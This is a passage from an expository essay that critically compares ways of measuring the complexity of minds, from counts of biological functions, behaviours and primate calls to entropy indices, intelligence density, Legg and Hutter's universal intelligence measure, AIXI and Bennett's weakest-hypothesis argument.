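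Human bias can also distort a count of functions. People know their own bodies and ecology best, and they are used to machines whose functions engineers have arranged to be easy to understand. McShea replies that natural selection determines what a function is, whether or not people notice it. Bias is then a practical problem, and a reason not to list functions from intuition. Someone who counts causal roles can't give this reply, because an observer has to choose which of an animal's abilities to look at.

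The last difficulty, and I think the most serious for minds, is arbitrary splitting.

One could count chewing as one function, or count chewing plants and chewing insects separately. McShea treats two functions as distinct if performance at each has varied independently, and heritably, at some point in the species' history. For example, chewing plants and crushing insects are two functions if one feature of the teeth affected how well animals chewed plants, a different feature affected how well they crushed insects, and selection acted on both. Chewing in general would count as a function only if selection had also acted on an aspect of chewing common to all foods.

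This answer is good in principle, but applying it requires knowing which traits varied and how selection acted on them, and McShea says biologists are largely ignorant of this for any species. It also doesn't settle how to count learned skills. Researchers could instead ask whether people can gain or lose two skills separately. After a stroke, some people can still write but can no longer read, which is a reason to count reading and writing as two functions. But the number of separations researchers find depends on how many tests they give and in what environment.

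### Counting parts instead of functions

Functions are hard to count directly, so biologists have often counted parts, such as cell types, and assumed that organisms with more kinds of parts have more functions. McShea tries to show why this might work.

A *part*, in McShea's sense, is a system whose components interact strongly with each other and weakly with everything else. Diamonds and cells are parts. A part can also be spread out in space, like a conference call between four people in different cities. Three of the four callers don't make a part, because they aren't isolated from the fourth. A behaviour can also be a part, as a pattern of activity in nerves and muscles. A part doesn't need a function, since a conference call that connects strangers by mistake is still a part.

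The argument then goes as follows.

1. Performing a function takes coordination, so the components involved must interact strongly.
2. Other activities must not disturb them. A bird whose wing convulsed whenever its beak closed on an insect would be in trouble.
3. Natural selection therefore tends to gather the components of each function into a part.
4. Two functions can share a part only if they make compatible demands on it at the same time, and this becomes less likely as the demands become more complicated.
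5. Most parts therefore have few functions, and the number of functions per part doesn't vary much.
6. If this holds in roughly the same way for different species, those with more types of part have more functions.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. McShea represents a function as a *state cycle*, a sequence of states that the components pass through. A mussel's shell can serve for defence, ballast and calcium storage at once because each requires only that the shell stay as it is. Chewing is more demanding, because the lower jaw has to pierce the food, then shear it, then grind it. A second function that needed the jaw to move in a different order at the same time would fail. The risk of conflict rises with the number of shared components and with the length and complexity of their cycles. McShea expects the chance of success to fall exponentially as more functions share the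 same components. For example, if each additional function had a one in five chance of being compatible, three additional functions would all be compatible in only one case out of 125.

McShea also considers a case in which functions are assigned to parts at random. If each of nine functions had an even chance of using any given part, more than 90 per cent of parts would have three or more functions. By the state-cycle argument, such an organism's functions would constantly interfere with one another.

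A little statistics shows why the variation matters. Let m be the average number of functions per part and s the standard deviation, a measure of how much that number varies. If each function belongs to a single part, an organism with N types of part has about

number of functions ≈ Nm ± s√N

so the typical error, as a fraction of the total, is s/(m√N). Suppose that parts with any number of functions from 0 to 100 are equally common, so that m is 50 and s is about 29. An organism with ten types of part then has about 500 functions, with a typical error of 18 per cent. With 1,000 types of part, the error is under 2 per cent. McShea accepts this point, which came from the palaeontologist David Raup, and so needs the limit on overlap only to make part counts reliable for organisms with few parts.

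### Does the argument work for brains?

The calculation assumes that each function belongs to one part, so it counts a function that uses several parts several times. Walking, for example, uses the backbone as well as the legs. This doesn't distort comparisons between species if functions use about the same number of parts in each. But if a typical function uses two parts in one species and twenty in another, the species with more parts may well have fewer functions. This is likely in brains. McShea mentions that memory may be spread through the brain without regard to the boundaries between parts.

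A more awkward problem is that the argument limits only what a part can do at one time. People use the windpipe both to breathe and to produce sound, but McShea says these functions don't truly overlap because people don't ordinarily do both at once. Much of the brain may work like this, with the same neurons helping to read a newspaper and later a road sign. McShea therefore treats the same components as a different type of part whenever they go through a different cycle. For example, biologists divide the workers in an ant colony into a few castes (groups with different body forms), each of which performs many tasks. McShea counts each caste as many types of part because its members do most of their tasks one at a time.

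This preserves the correlation, but researchers can no longer count the parts by looking at anatomy. They have to find out which cycles the neurons go through, which means finding out what the animal does. Counting a brain's parts then comes close to counting behaviours, with all the difficulties that counting parts was meant to avoid.

Research on ants also suggests that the relationship between parts and functions might not be linear. In a model by Oster and Wilson, who studied castes in the 1970s, the number of castes grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. If parts and functions followed the same rule, doubling the parts would roughly square the number of functions. More parts would still mean more functions, but a part count would badly understate the difference between a simple organism and a complicated one.

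The sixth step is that functions are distributed over parts in much the same way in different species. McShea says this is safest to assume for close relatives, so cats and clams are one of the comparisons for which the argument is least reliable. McShea cites a count of anatomical terms, about 1,000 for mammals and 300 for clams, which agrees with the intuition. But anatomists may also have taken more care to name the parts of animals that resemble themselves.

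A cell inside a body can leave many jobs to the rest of the body, so a free-living cell should have more functions and, if McShea is right, more parts. In a small sample, McShea found that free-living cells did have more visible parts, and the difference was statistically significant. The result fits the argument, but it is indirect evidence because McShea did not measure the cells' functions. McShea calls the case mainly theoretical and says that "considerable skepticism is appropriate" until somebody tests it properly.

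One study compared parts within the brains of different species. Honeybees have four subtypes of Kenyon cell, a neuron found in the mushroom bodies, where insects combine information from the senses and store memories. Oya, Kohno and colleagues (2017), in *Increased complexity of mushroom body Kenyon cell subtypes in the brain*, examined four species from the order that includes bees and wasps, and linked a greater variety of these cells to the evolution of behaviour. McShea would predict this link, but four species is a very small sample, and because they are related, they may share both traits simply because they inherited them together.

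### Counting behaviours

Most researchers who quantify an animal's abilities use the size of its behavioural repertoire, which they take from an *ethogram*, a catalogue of everything observers have seen the species do. In *Neuroscientist's Embarrassment*, Changizi (2010) describes collecting mid-twentieth-century ethograms of mammals for a study published in 2003. The number of behaviours correlated strongly with relative brain size, meaning brain size compared with that expected for an animal of the same weight, but not with absolute brain size.

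A mind with a longer description may not always have more abilities. A list of synapses grows with the absolute size of the brain, so a large animal with an ordinary brain for its weight needs more storage than a small animal with an unusually big one. Going by Changizi's result, the small animal will tend to have more behaviours. This comparison is only indirect evidence about Kolmogorov complexity, because nobody knows how far the large animal's list would compress.

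*Are bigger brains better?* (2009) cites the highly differentiated movements and extensive social life of many insects as evidence that an animal with a very small brain can have a rich behavioural repertoire. According to *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees*, a large mammal's brain is about a million times the size of an insect's, but its repertoire is not much bigger. The smallest known insects have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer, and *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that they can still fly, mate and search for hosts, among other things.

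Behavioural repertoires seem much more likely to miss most of what a mammal's brain does than almost all of that brain is to be superfluous. An observer writes "foraging" once for a bee and once for a chimpanzee, even if the chimpanzee remembers which of several hundred trees will soon have fruit. The bee study suggests that extra neurons may make the senses more precise, add detail to perception and increase storage. These changes would improve functions the animal already has, so a plain count would miss them.

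The length of an ethogram also depends on how finely the observer divides behaviour. Someone watching a pig for 24 hours may settle for ten categories, while someone studying how pigs fight may need ten for fighting alone. When the ethograms of two species come from different researchers, any difference in length therefore partly reflects how each researcher divided behaviour.

### How many calls does a monkey have?

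Calls should be easier to count than behaviours in general, because researchers can record and compare them. In 2005 McComb and Semple reported that primate species that had evolved larger vocal repertoires also tended to have evolved larger groups and to spend more time grooming. Many researchers took this as evidence that social life drives the evolution of communication.

Adriano Lameira of the University of Warwick came to a different conclusion in a 2026 study in *Biology Letters*. *Body Size and Habitat, Not Sociality, Predict How Many Calls a Primate Makes*, an article from Primatology.net, describes the method. Lameira gathered 86 studies of 77 species and tested whether brain size, body size, group size and habitat predicted the number of calls, accounting for similarities between related species. Neither brain size (p = 0.61) nor group size (p = 0.086) had a detectable effect at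 the usual threshold of 0.05, and the estimate for group size was slightly negative.

The effect of body size depended on habitat (p = 0.027). Among species that live in trees, the number of calls rose with body mass to the power 0.352, so a species twice as heavy would have about 28 per cent more calls. Species that spend more than a tenth of their time on the ground showed no detectable relationship. Infobae's *No es el tamaño del cerebro* (2026) reports Lameira's suggestion that animals in more varied surroundings have more use for different calls, which would explain why species that live both in trees and on the ground had the most calls for their size.

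The result for brain size is hard to interpret because brain mass and body mass are closely correlated in primates, which makes their effects difficult to separate. Where a species' brain mass was unknown, Lameira estimated it from body mass, and these estimates can't show any effect of the brain beyond that of the body. Total brain size may also be the wrong measure. *Neural Correlates of Vocal Repertoire in Primates* (2018) found that species with more calls had relatively larger cortical association areas, which help control voluntary behaviour.

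Schniter and Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2026), in *Evolution of primate vocal repertoires*, give averages for 42 species that show how loosely brain size and call counts are related across the main groups:

| Group | Species | Average brain volume (cm³) | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes, without humans | 4 | 404 | 13.4 |
| Old World monkeys | 15 | 89 | 17.3 |
| New World monkeys | 11 | 29 | 15.8 |
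| Lemurs, lorises and galagos | 12 | 17 | 10.9 |

The number of different calls a species makes is a poor proxy for the number of functions its mind performs. The great apes have brains more than four times the size of Old World monkeys' brains but about four fewer calls, so counting calls would imply that a typical monkey can do more than a chimpanzee or a gorilla.

The counts have also changed. Schniter and Peñaherrera-Aguirre looked for newer studies of the species in McComb and Semple's data and revised the numbers for 13 of them. Eight went down and five went up, and the average for the 13 fell from 18.1 calls to 12.6. Many of the older counts had split calls that shade into one another into separate types, whereas newer studies often use machine learning to group recordings by how similar they sound. In other cases, detailed recordings revealed calls that earlier observers had missed.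 This 30 per cent fall in the average, which involved no change in the animals, is about as large as the effect Lameira found for doubling a tree-dweller's body mass. Lameira used the highest published count for each species, which probably favours species that many people have studied and studies that split calls finely.

As with chewing plants and chewing insects, there may be no correct number of call types when one call grades smoothly into another. Massen (2026), in *The complex, graded vocal repertoire of the social Rüppell's vulture*, handled this with fuzzy clustering, which lets a call belong partly to several types. The 2,500 calls recorded from 35 captive vultures included both distinct and graded types, and the repertoire was larger than researchers had assumed.

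Combinations make the choice of unit even more important. Superinteressante's *Comunicação de chimpanzés pode ser mais complexa do que se pensava* describes a study of nearly 5,000 recordings from 46 wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast. The researchers distinguished 12 types of call, which the chimpanzees combined into 390 different sequences, and the researchers were still finding new sequences when the fieldwork ended. The size of the repertoire is therefore 12 or at least 390, depending on whether one counts calls or sequences. McComb and Semple's rules leave out combinations. Neither 12 nor 390 is a count of functions, because two sequences may serve the same function and a single call may serve different functions in different situations.

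### Indices of behavioural complexity

Some researchers try to improve on a bare list by also measuring how often an animal does each thing and in what order. The usual starting point is Shannon's entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next item:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time, or of events, that belongs to behaviour i. An animal that divides its time equally between four behaviours scores 2 bits. An animal that spends 93 per cent of its time asleep and 1 per cent on each of seven other behaviours scores only about 0.56 bits, even though it has twice as many behaviours.

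Rebout, Lone and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring complexity in organisms and organizations*, use this entropy formula to measure three properties of a system. Diversity concerns how many categories of element the system has and how evenly the elements are spread across them, flexibility concerns how much the elements vary, and combinability concerns how they connect. They divide each entropy by its maximum possible value to give each property a score between 0 and 1, then add the three scores.

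As a worked example, Rebout and colleagues compared the social systems of two species of macaque. Rhesus macaques have a steep hierarchy and strongly prefer their relatives, while Tonkean macaques are more tolerant. To measure diversity, they used the proportions of adult males, adult females and young. For flexibility, they used the behaviours monkeys use to make up after a fight and the situations in which they bare their teeth. For combinability, they used how far monkeys prefer to groom their relatives and how one-sided their conflicts are.

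| | Rhesus macaques | Tonkean macaques |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 0.890 | 0.979 |
| Flexibility | 0.477 | 0.624 |
| Combinability | 0.389 | 0.932 |
| Total | 1.76 | 2.54 |

About 70 per cent of the gap comes from combinability. When one rhesus macaque attacks another, the winner is usually clear, but Tonkean macaques often fight back. Fighting back makes the Tonkean group less predictable, but it doesn't show that a Tonkean macaque can do more than a rhesus macaque.

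Dividing by the maximum also removes most of what a function count is supposed to measure. A system with two equally common categories scores 1 for diversity, and so does a system with 200. Rebout and colleagues divide by the maximum to compare systems with different numbers of categories, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure unpredictability. But an animal could learn a hundred new skills without raising its score if it used all its skills equally often before and after.

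Entropy also gives random behaviour the highest score, which brings back the noise that a function count was meant to exclude. Rebout and colleagues accept that complexity lies somewhere between order and randomness, but argue that living things never become completely disordered. Raudies and Gygax (2024), in *The construction of a measure of behavioural complexity*, take the problem more seriously. They want to measure how well farm animals are coping with their surroundings, and they object that entropy can go up when a distressed animal adds a pointless repetitive habit to its ordinary behaviour. The same objection applies to a simple repertoire count, because the habit adds an entry to the list even if it serves no function.

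Raudies and Gygax combined 14 features of behaviour sequences, including the number of behaviours, the entropy and the variation in how long each behaviour lasts. They tested the combination on simulated animals, each of which changed behaviour about 1,000 times in 24 hours, a figure they based on videos of pigs. They varied the number of behaviours from 5 to 20, along with three settings that controlled how long each behaviour lasted.

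Principal component analysis, which merges features that rise and fall together, reduced the features to two scores. One, which Raudies and Gygax call general complexity, accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between sequences, and the other, state variability, for about 28 per cent. Both scores rose with the number of behaviours and fell with the share of short-lived behaviours, the two settings that had the largest effects.

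The number of behaviours matters a lot even in an index built from 14 features. But the simulation's designers set how many behaviours each animal had, while an observer of real pigs has to decide where one behaviour ends and the next begins. When Raudies and Gygax applied the method to three sets of real data, the features combined in similar but not identical ways, so an animal's score could depend partly on which other animals were in the data.

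## Measures that combine description length with performance

A table listing every product up to 100 × 100 has a far longer description than the school method of multiplication, which gives the same answers. Counting functions gives them the same score, because each performs one function. Neither measure reflects the school method's main advantage, which is that it produces many answers from few rules. Several researchers have therefore tried to combine description length and performance in one formula.

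In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is a hard test case for these measures. It stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, looks up the conversation so far, and prints the matching reply. A judge exchanging typed messages with the machine and with a person couldn't tell them apart, so the machine would pass the Turing test. But it only looks up replies, so Block argued that good behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. Counting conversational functions would give the machine the same score as a person, while measuring the length of an entry-by-entry description would rank it as more complex than anything that has ever existed.

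### Answers per bit

Choi divides one quantity by the other. The *intelligence density* of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where C(S) is the length of the program and data that specify the system, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can give in response to different inputs. Because of the logarithm, unrelated abilities add up. A system with 1,000 possible answers in one domain and 1,000 in another can give a million pairs of answers, and the logarithm of a million is the sum of the other two logarithms.

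Two outputs o and o′ are independent if knowing one is no help in describing the other:

K(o|o′) ≈ K(o) and K(o′|o) ≈ K(o′)

This condition excludes rivers and rocks. Choi argues that it also answers Putnam's claim that every physical object carries out every computation. Water runs downhill on slopes of 30 and 31 degrees, but anyone who has seen the first can predict the second. A river therefore has about one independent output, and the logarithm of that number is about zero.

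With logarithms to base 2 and lengths in bits, the examples come out as follows:

| System | Description length (bits) | log₂ N | Intelligence density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication table, 10 × 10 | 700 | 6.6 | 0.01 |
| Multiplication table, 100 × 100 | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.00019 |
| School method, n-digit numbers | 800 | 6.6n | 6.6n/800 |
| One logic gate | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Circuit that adds n-bit numbers | proportional to n | 2n | constant |
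| Block's table, 100-word conversations | 10⁴⁰³ | 1,300 | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |

(Choi prints 0.00005 for the second row, apparently using a base-10 logarithm.) For one-digit numbers, the school method scores slightly below the small table because it contains that table plus some rules. For two-digit numbers, it scores 0.017, almost ninety times the large table's score, and its score keeps rising as the numbers get longer.

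That growth matters more to Choi than the score at any one size. Choi says a system *knows* a domain if N grows without limit as the problems get bigger while C stays fixed, so that I also grows without limit. A single logic gate has a higher density than the school method until the numbers reach 31 digits, but it does not count as knowing anything because its density never changes.

The adding circuit doesn't know addition either. To add numbers twice as long, it needs about twice as many parts, so log N and C grow together. A person who adds on paper, carrying digits from column to column, does know addition, because the same few rules work for numbers of any length. This distinction is odd, because an ordinary adding circuit is a chain of identical units, each of which adds one column and passes on the carry. A single unit that is fed the columns one at a time can add numbers of any length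 with a fixed description. So whether this hardware knows addition depends on whether the repetition happens inside or outside the system. Choi treats both the paper and the loop as external, but also writes that C includes whatever drives the repetition.

If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, and Block's table needs a stored reply of about 1,300 bits for each. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table would still be impossible without the gibberish, because even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. Choi adds that no finite table is enough if the judge may ask for the product of any two numbers, since one question outside the stored range would expose it.

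Intelligence density can distinguish a table from an algorithm only if C is the length of the system as it stands, not the length of its shortest description. If C were Kolmogorov complexity, it would be almost as small for the 100 × 100 table as for the school method, and the two would have about the same density on two-digit numbers. C would also be much smaller for Block's table. If a program of moderate length can hold a sensible conversation, a slightly longer program can run it on all 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations and print the whole table.

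### Systems that pass too easily

Suppose a 20-bit program prints whatever it receives. It has 10ⁿ possible outputs for n-digit inputs, and nearly all of them are patternless and unrelated to one another. Its density is therefore about 3.3n/20, which grows without limit and is twenty times that of the school method. By Choi's definition, the program knows its domain. The proof that short repetitive programs qualify also covers a program that only copies, because the proof relies on the fact that a fixed program can't compress a patternless input much, so the output must be patternless too.

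Crediting a system only with the information it adds to its input would not repair the definition. Once the input is given, the output of any deterministic program can be described in about C bits, by stating the program. This is also true of the school method, whose answers vary only because the numbers people give it vary. Counting information also doesn't capture the extra work that multiplying takes compared with copying.

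Choi rejects pseudo-random generators, which are programs that turn a starting number into a long sequence that looks patternless. Choi's reason is that each number in the sequence determines the next, so the outputs aren't independent. But those outputs come from the same run, and neighbouring products are just as closely related. For example, 756 × 91 is 756 more than 756 × 90. Products count as independent only because Choi compares products of unrelated numbers. A generator's runs are also unrelated if each starts from a new, unrelated number, and a generator that accepts starting numbers of any length passes the test. Choi concedes that a source of true randomness technically passes.

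The independence condition is also harder to satisfy than the worked figures suggest. If outputs are a million bits long, any collection of more than 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them must include two that begin with the same 10,000 bits, so knowing one shortens the description of the other by 1 per cent. If that is too much overlap for independence, at most about 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs can be independent, and the logarithm of N is only a hundredth of what it would be if all of them counted. It still grows in proportion to the length of the outputs, so the conclusion about who knows multiplication holds, but the decimals in the table don't mean much.

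It also isn't clear what N counts. The definition refers to outputs, but for multiplication Choi counts pairs of inputs. A 10 × 10 table has 100 entries but only 42 different products, since 12, for example, appears four times. The logarithm makes this difference small. But for addition, counting outputs instead of pairs halves the score, because two n-digit numbers can form 10²ⁿ pairs but fewer than 2 × 10ⁿ sums.

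For programs that answer yes-or-no questions, the result depends on whether N counts inputs or outputs. A program that tests whether a number is prime has a fixed description and can handle numbers of any length, but it has only two possible outputs. If N counts outputs, the program counts as knowing no more than a logic gate. If N counts inputs, the program qualifies, but so does a river, because it can flow down an endless variety of slopes. Treating the program's answers to a thousand numbers as a single output would make N large, but the same method would make a single logic gate count as knowing its domain.

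### Whether the answers are right

Choi deliberately keeps correctness out of the formula. He calls a system whose density grows without limit but whose answers are wrong "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer, not an unintelligent one". Whether an answer is right depends on the domain. For example, 1 + 1 = 0 is right in the arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1. On this view, the copying program has mastered copying and fails at multiplication, and only someone who specifies the domain can say which matters.

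This reply is fair, and requiring correctness makes "knowing" a sensible test, because a system of fixed size must answer correctly over an unlimited range. But someone then has to choose the domain and check the answers, which is most of the work of counting functions.

Density can't rank whole minds, because it is an average over everything the mind contains. Choi puts a brain at about 10¹⁴ bits, so a person who multiplies ten-digit numbers on paper has a density of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ for that task, while the school method alone has a density of 0.08. If the person had a million other abilities with equally many answers, the brain's total density would rise only to about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Choi accepts this, and describes low density as a consequence of breadth. Density also falls when a child memorises a multiplication table they could have worked out by repeated addition, even though the child becomes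 faster.

In *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Fagan (2026) divides the amount of successful output a system produces over some period, in units of information, by the amount of information it must keep stored to do so. Fagan compares a lookup table, which has a separate reply for every prompt, with a compressed model, which has a stock of reusable pieces and rules for combining them. If there are a trillion possible prompts and replies average ten words, the table stores 10¹³ words, so it scores 10⁻⁷ when it produces a million words of correct replies. If longer prompts raise the number of possibilities to 10¹⁶, the table's score for the same output falls to 10⁻¹¹. The compressed model's score stays the same, provided that its rules needn't grow as the prompts get longer. Fagan assumes they needn't because language and the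 world have regularities.

A program that copies its input would score zero at translation by this measure, which is an improvement. But the numerator has no logarithm and no independence condition, so repeating something counts as much as doing something new. A thermostat with a 100-bit description that sends a correct on-or-off signal every minute for a year scores more than 5,000. A language model with a ten-billion-bit description that writes a million words scores about 0.001. Fagan calls the ratio "operational consciousness", but it measures how efficiently a system uses storage, and nothing in the derivation concerns experience.

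One can also apply compression to a record of what a system does. Zenil (2014), in *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems*, starts a system from many different initial conditions, compresses each record of its behaviour, and measures how much the compressed lengths differ as the system runs for longer. A rock does almost nothing whatever happens to it, so all its records compress to almost nothing. If a system behaves randomly regardless of its input, its records are all about equally hard to compress. Both score low, while a system whose behaviour depends heavily on its input scores high, which Zenil takes as a sign that it can be programmed. The measure needs no list of tasks and can be estimated with ordinary compression software. However, it detects only that a system reacts to its surroundings, and the reactions may be useless.

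### Weighting the tasks by description length

Shane Legg, whose theorem about predictors came up earlier, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter put description length in a different place. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, develop this into a score for any agent π:

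Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other factor is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

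There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, and under these weights agents that reason in the same way score higher. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which may be very different from its difficulty. An environment with an intricate history can be easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

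The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random gets a very low score because it does badly almost everywhere. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also gets a very low score, because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment but badly in most others. An agent scores higher than both if it keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that has earned the most reward. This agent fails if the reward comes from alternating between two actions, because it doesn't take its own last action into account. A version that remembers two steps can learn to alternate.

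That version still fails in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns a large reward. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earn more than five times as much as resting. An agent must look at least two rewards ahead to recognise this, and an agent that does so scores higher still.

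One can read Υ as a function count in which every environment is a task. Partial success adds to the score, so Υ could reflect that grey squirrels climb better than black bears, a difference that a plain count leaves out. Nobody has to choose the tasks, because Υ includes every computable one.

The agent's own description length doesn't appear in the formula. Legg and Hutter apply this to Block's machine, and say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. Block's machine would score low because it can only converse, but a table that covered enough environments would get full credit. Choi's formula would give the same table almost no credit, because it measures how economically an agent performs, while Legg and Hutter's measures how well it performs.

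Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable quantity that also counts running time. The C-Test, a set of puzzles, already does something similar for letter sequences. It gives "a, d, g, j" a complexity of 9 and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" a complexity of 12 (the next letters are m and g). But people who take the C-Test only have to predict a sequence, whereas an agent in the slide environment has to act.

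### AIXI

AIXI, an agent Hutter had already described, has the highest possible score because it maximises the sum that defines Υ. It gives a weight of 2^(−K(μ)) to each computable environment μ that is consistent with what has happened so far, then takes the action with the greatest expected reward, averaged over these environments.

AIXI can be defined in a few lines, but no program can carry out the definition, because it requires K, which is uncomputable. AIXI therefore has no finite description length in the sense of a program that reproduces its behaviour, and its short definition does not show that an extremely simple mind could outperform every other. Legg's theorem still applies to predictors that a computer can run, so they need long programs to learn everything up to a high level of complexity.

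Although the measure is designed to reward general ability, a lookup table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI on it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, everything after the twentieth step is worth less than a millionth of the total. If the environment also has only two possible responses at each step, a table of about a million entries can hold what AIXI would do in every situation up to that point. An agent that follows the table and then does anything at all scores within a millionth of the maximum, although no general procedure can find the right entries.

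A high score also doesn't guarantee success in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with a lot of knowledge about Earth would do better here than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

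### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The weights in Υ depend on K, which depends on the reference machine. A 20-bit change in K hardly matters when measuring a very long string, but Υ uses K as an exponent, so the same change alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter show that this is enough to reverse the ranking of agents.

Leike and Hutter take AIXI as built on one reference machine and find its first action. They then define an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference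 machine gives it a score as close to the top score as one likes.

The ranking can also go wrong if the measure stays fixed and AIXI is built on a different machine. Leike and Hutter construct one that gives a very high weight to an environment where any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine earns a reasonable reward, AIXI sticks to it, and so never discovers that departing from it would have been harmless. If the routine predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI does the same, which is worse than random guessing. A pure predictor would recover from such a bad initial weighting because it sees the next bit whatever it guesses, while an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

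Legg and Hutter had expected that switching from one simple reference machine to another would make little difference to highly capable agents. The 2015 results don't refute this, because they use machines designed to cause trouble. But no theorem supports it either, and it is hard to say which machines are too unnatural to use. One might require that ordinary programs need only a short translator to run on the new machine. But the machine that ties AIXI to a routine can meet this requirement with about ten extra bits, if AIXI only has to keep to the routine while it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. A short program can also simulate that machine on an ordinary one if the routine is simple. Measuring a translator's length also requires a reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but he found no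 stable answer.

So an agent's place in the ranking says something about the agent and something about the machine, and no known result separates the two.

### The least restrictive hypothesis

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, disputes the assumption behind all this work on prediction and agents that short hypotheses are a good guide to what will happen next. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples so far, Bennett would choose the *weakest*, the one that rules out the least. A hypothesis's weakness is the number of more specific statements compatible with it in some fixed, finite language. A shorter hypothesis isn't necessarily weaker. "All things are blue crabs" is short but rules out nearly everything, while a long sentence may rule out nothing.

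The paper describes a small case with six possible outcomes, each a list of letters. The examples seen so far show that two of them are correct. The rule "contains z" fits, and only those two outcomes satisfy it. The rule "contains j and k" also fits, but it is longer, and four outcomes satisfy it. In a new situation where neither of the first two outcomes is possible, the short rule allows no answer, while the longer rule still allows one.

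Bennett's proof counts the tasks that each rule could fit. Three of the six outcomes lie outside the situations already seen, so there are eight possible sets of correct answers among them. The longer rule allows two of these three outcomes, which covers four of the eight sets, and the shorter rule allows none, which covers only the empty set. If all tasks are equally likely, the longer rule has a one in two chance of fitting the task and the shorter rule has a one in eight chance, because each extra outcome that a rule allows doubles its chance.

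But if all tasks are equally likely, it is hard to see how anybody could learn anything. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions that turn each number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. Suppose that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the three examples, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer for 0. If every function is equally likely, the examples don't help, and 9 is as good a guess as 0. Evolution would face the same problem. If a population began with equal numbers of creatures computing each possible function, and each day only those that gave the right answer for a new number survived, the survivors of three days would do no better than chance on the fourth.

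Bennett gets a different result because the proof uses a looser standard for generalising than the paper's own definition. Under that definition, a hypothesis generalises only if it allows exactly the correct outcomes in each situation. For any given collection of situations, each hypothesis therefore matches exactly one set of correct outcomes, however weak it is, so weakness is no advantage when all sets are equally likely. The proof instead counts every set of outcomes that a hypothesis allows, even though the hypothesis may also allow wrong ones. By that count, the best hypothesis for someone who has seen no examples is one that allows everything, as Bennett acknowledges.

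The experiments are better evidence, because they use real arithmetic and not tasks drawn at random. A program saw some of the 16 possible sums, or products, of two two-bit numbers and had to reconstruct all 16. It did so once with the weakest logical formula that fitted and once with the shortest. The share of trials in which it got everything right was:

| Task | Cases seen | Weakest formula | Shortest formula |
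|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest formula did better throughout, by a factor of 1.1 to 5. The factor of 5 comes from the row where both nearly always failed. With 14 cases, the advantage is large and well outside the margin of error.

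The result depends on the language used, which could express hypotheses only with "and", "or" and "not" applied to single bits. In a language with an instruction for addition, the shortest hypothesis that fitted would probably be "add the numbers", which would be right every time. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that length depends on language, and propose measuring it relative to everything the learner already has access to. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "Text of Hamlet" completely describe the play. They prove that another predictor can outperform one built on this principle only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data.

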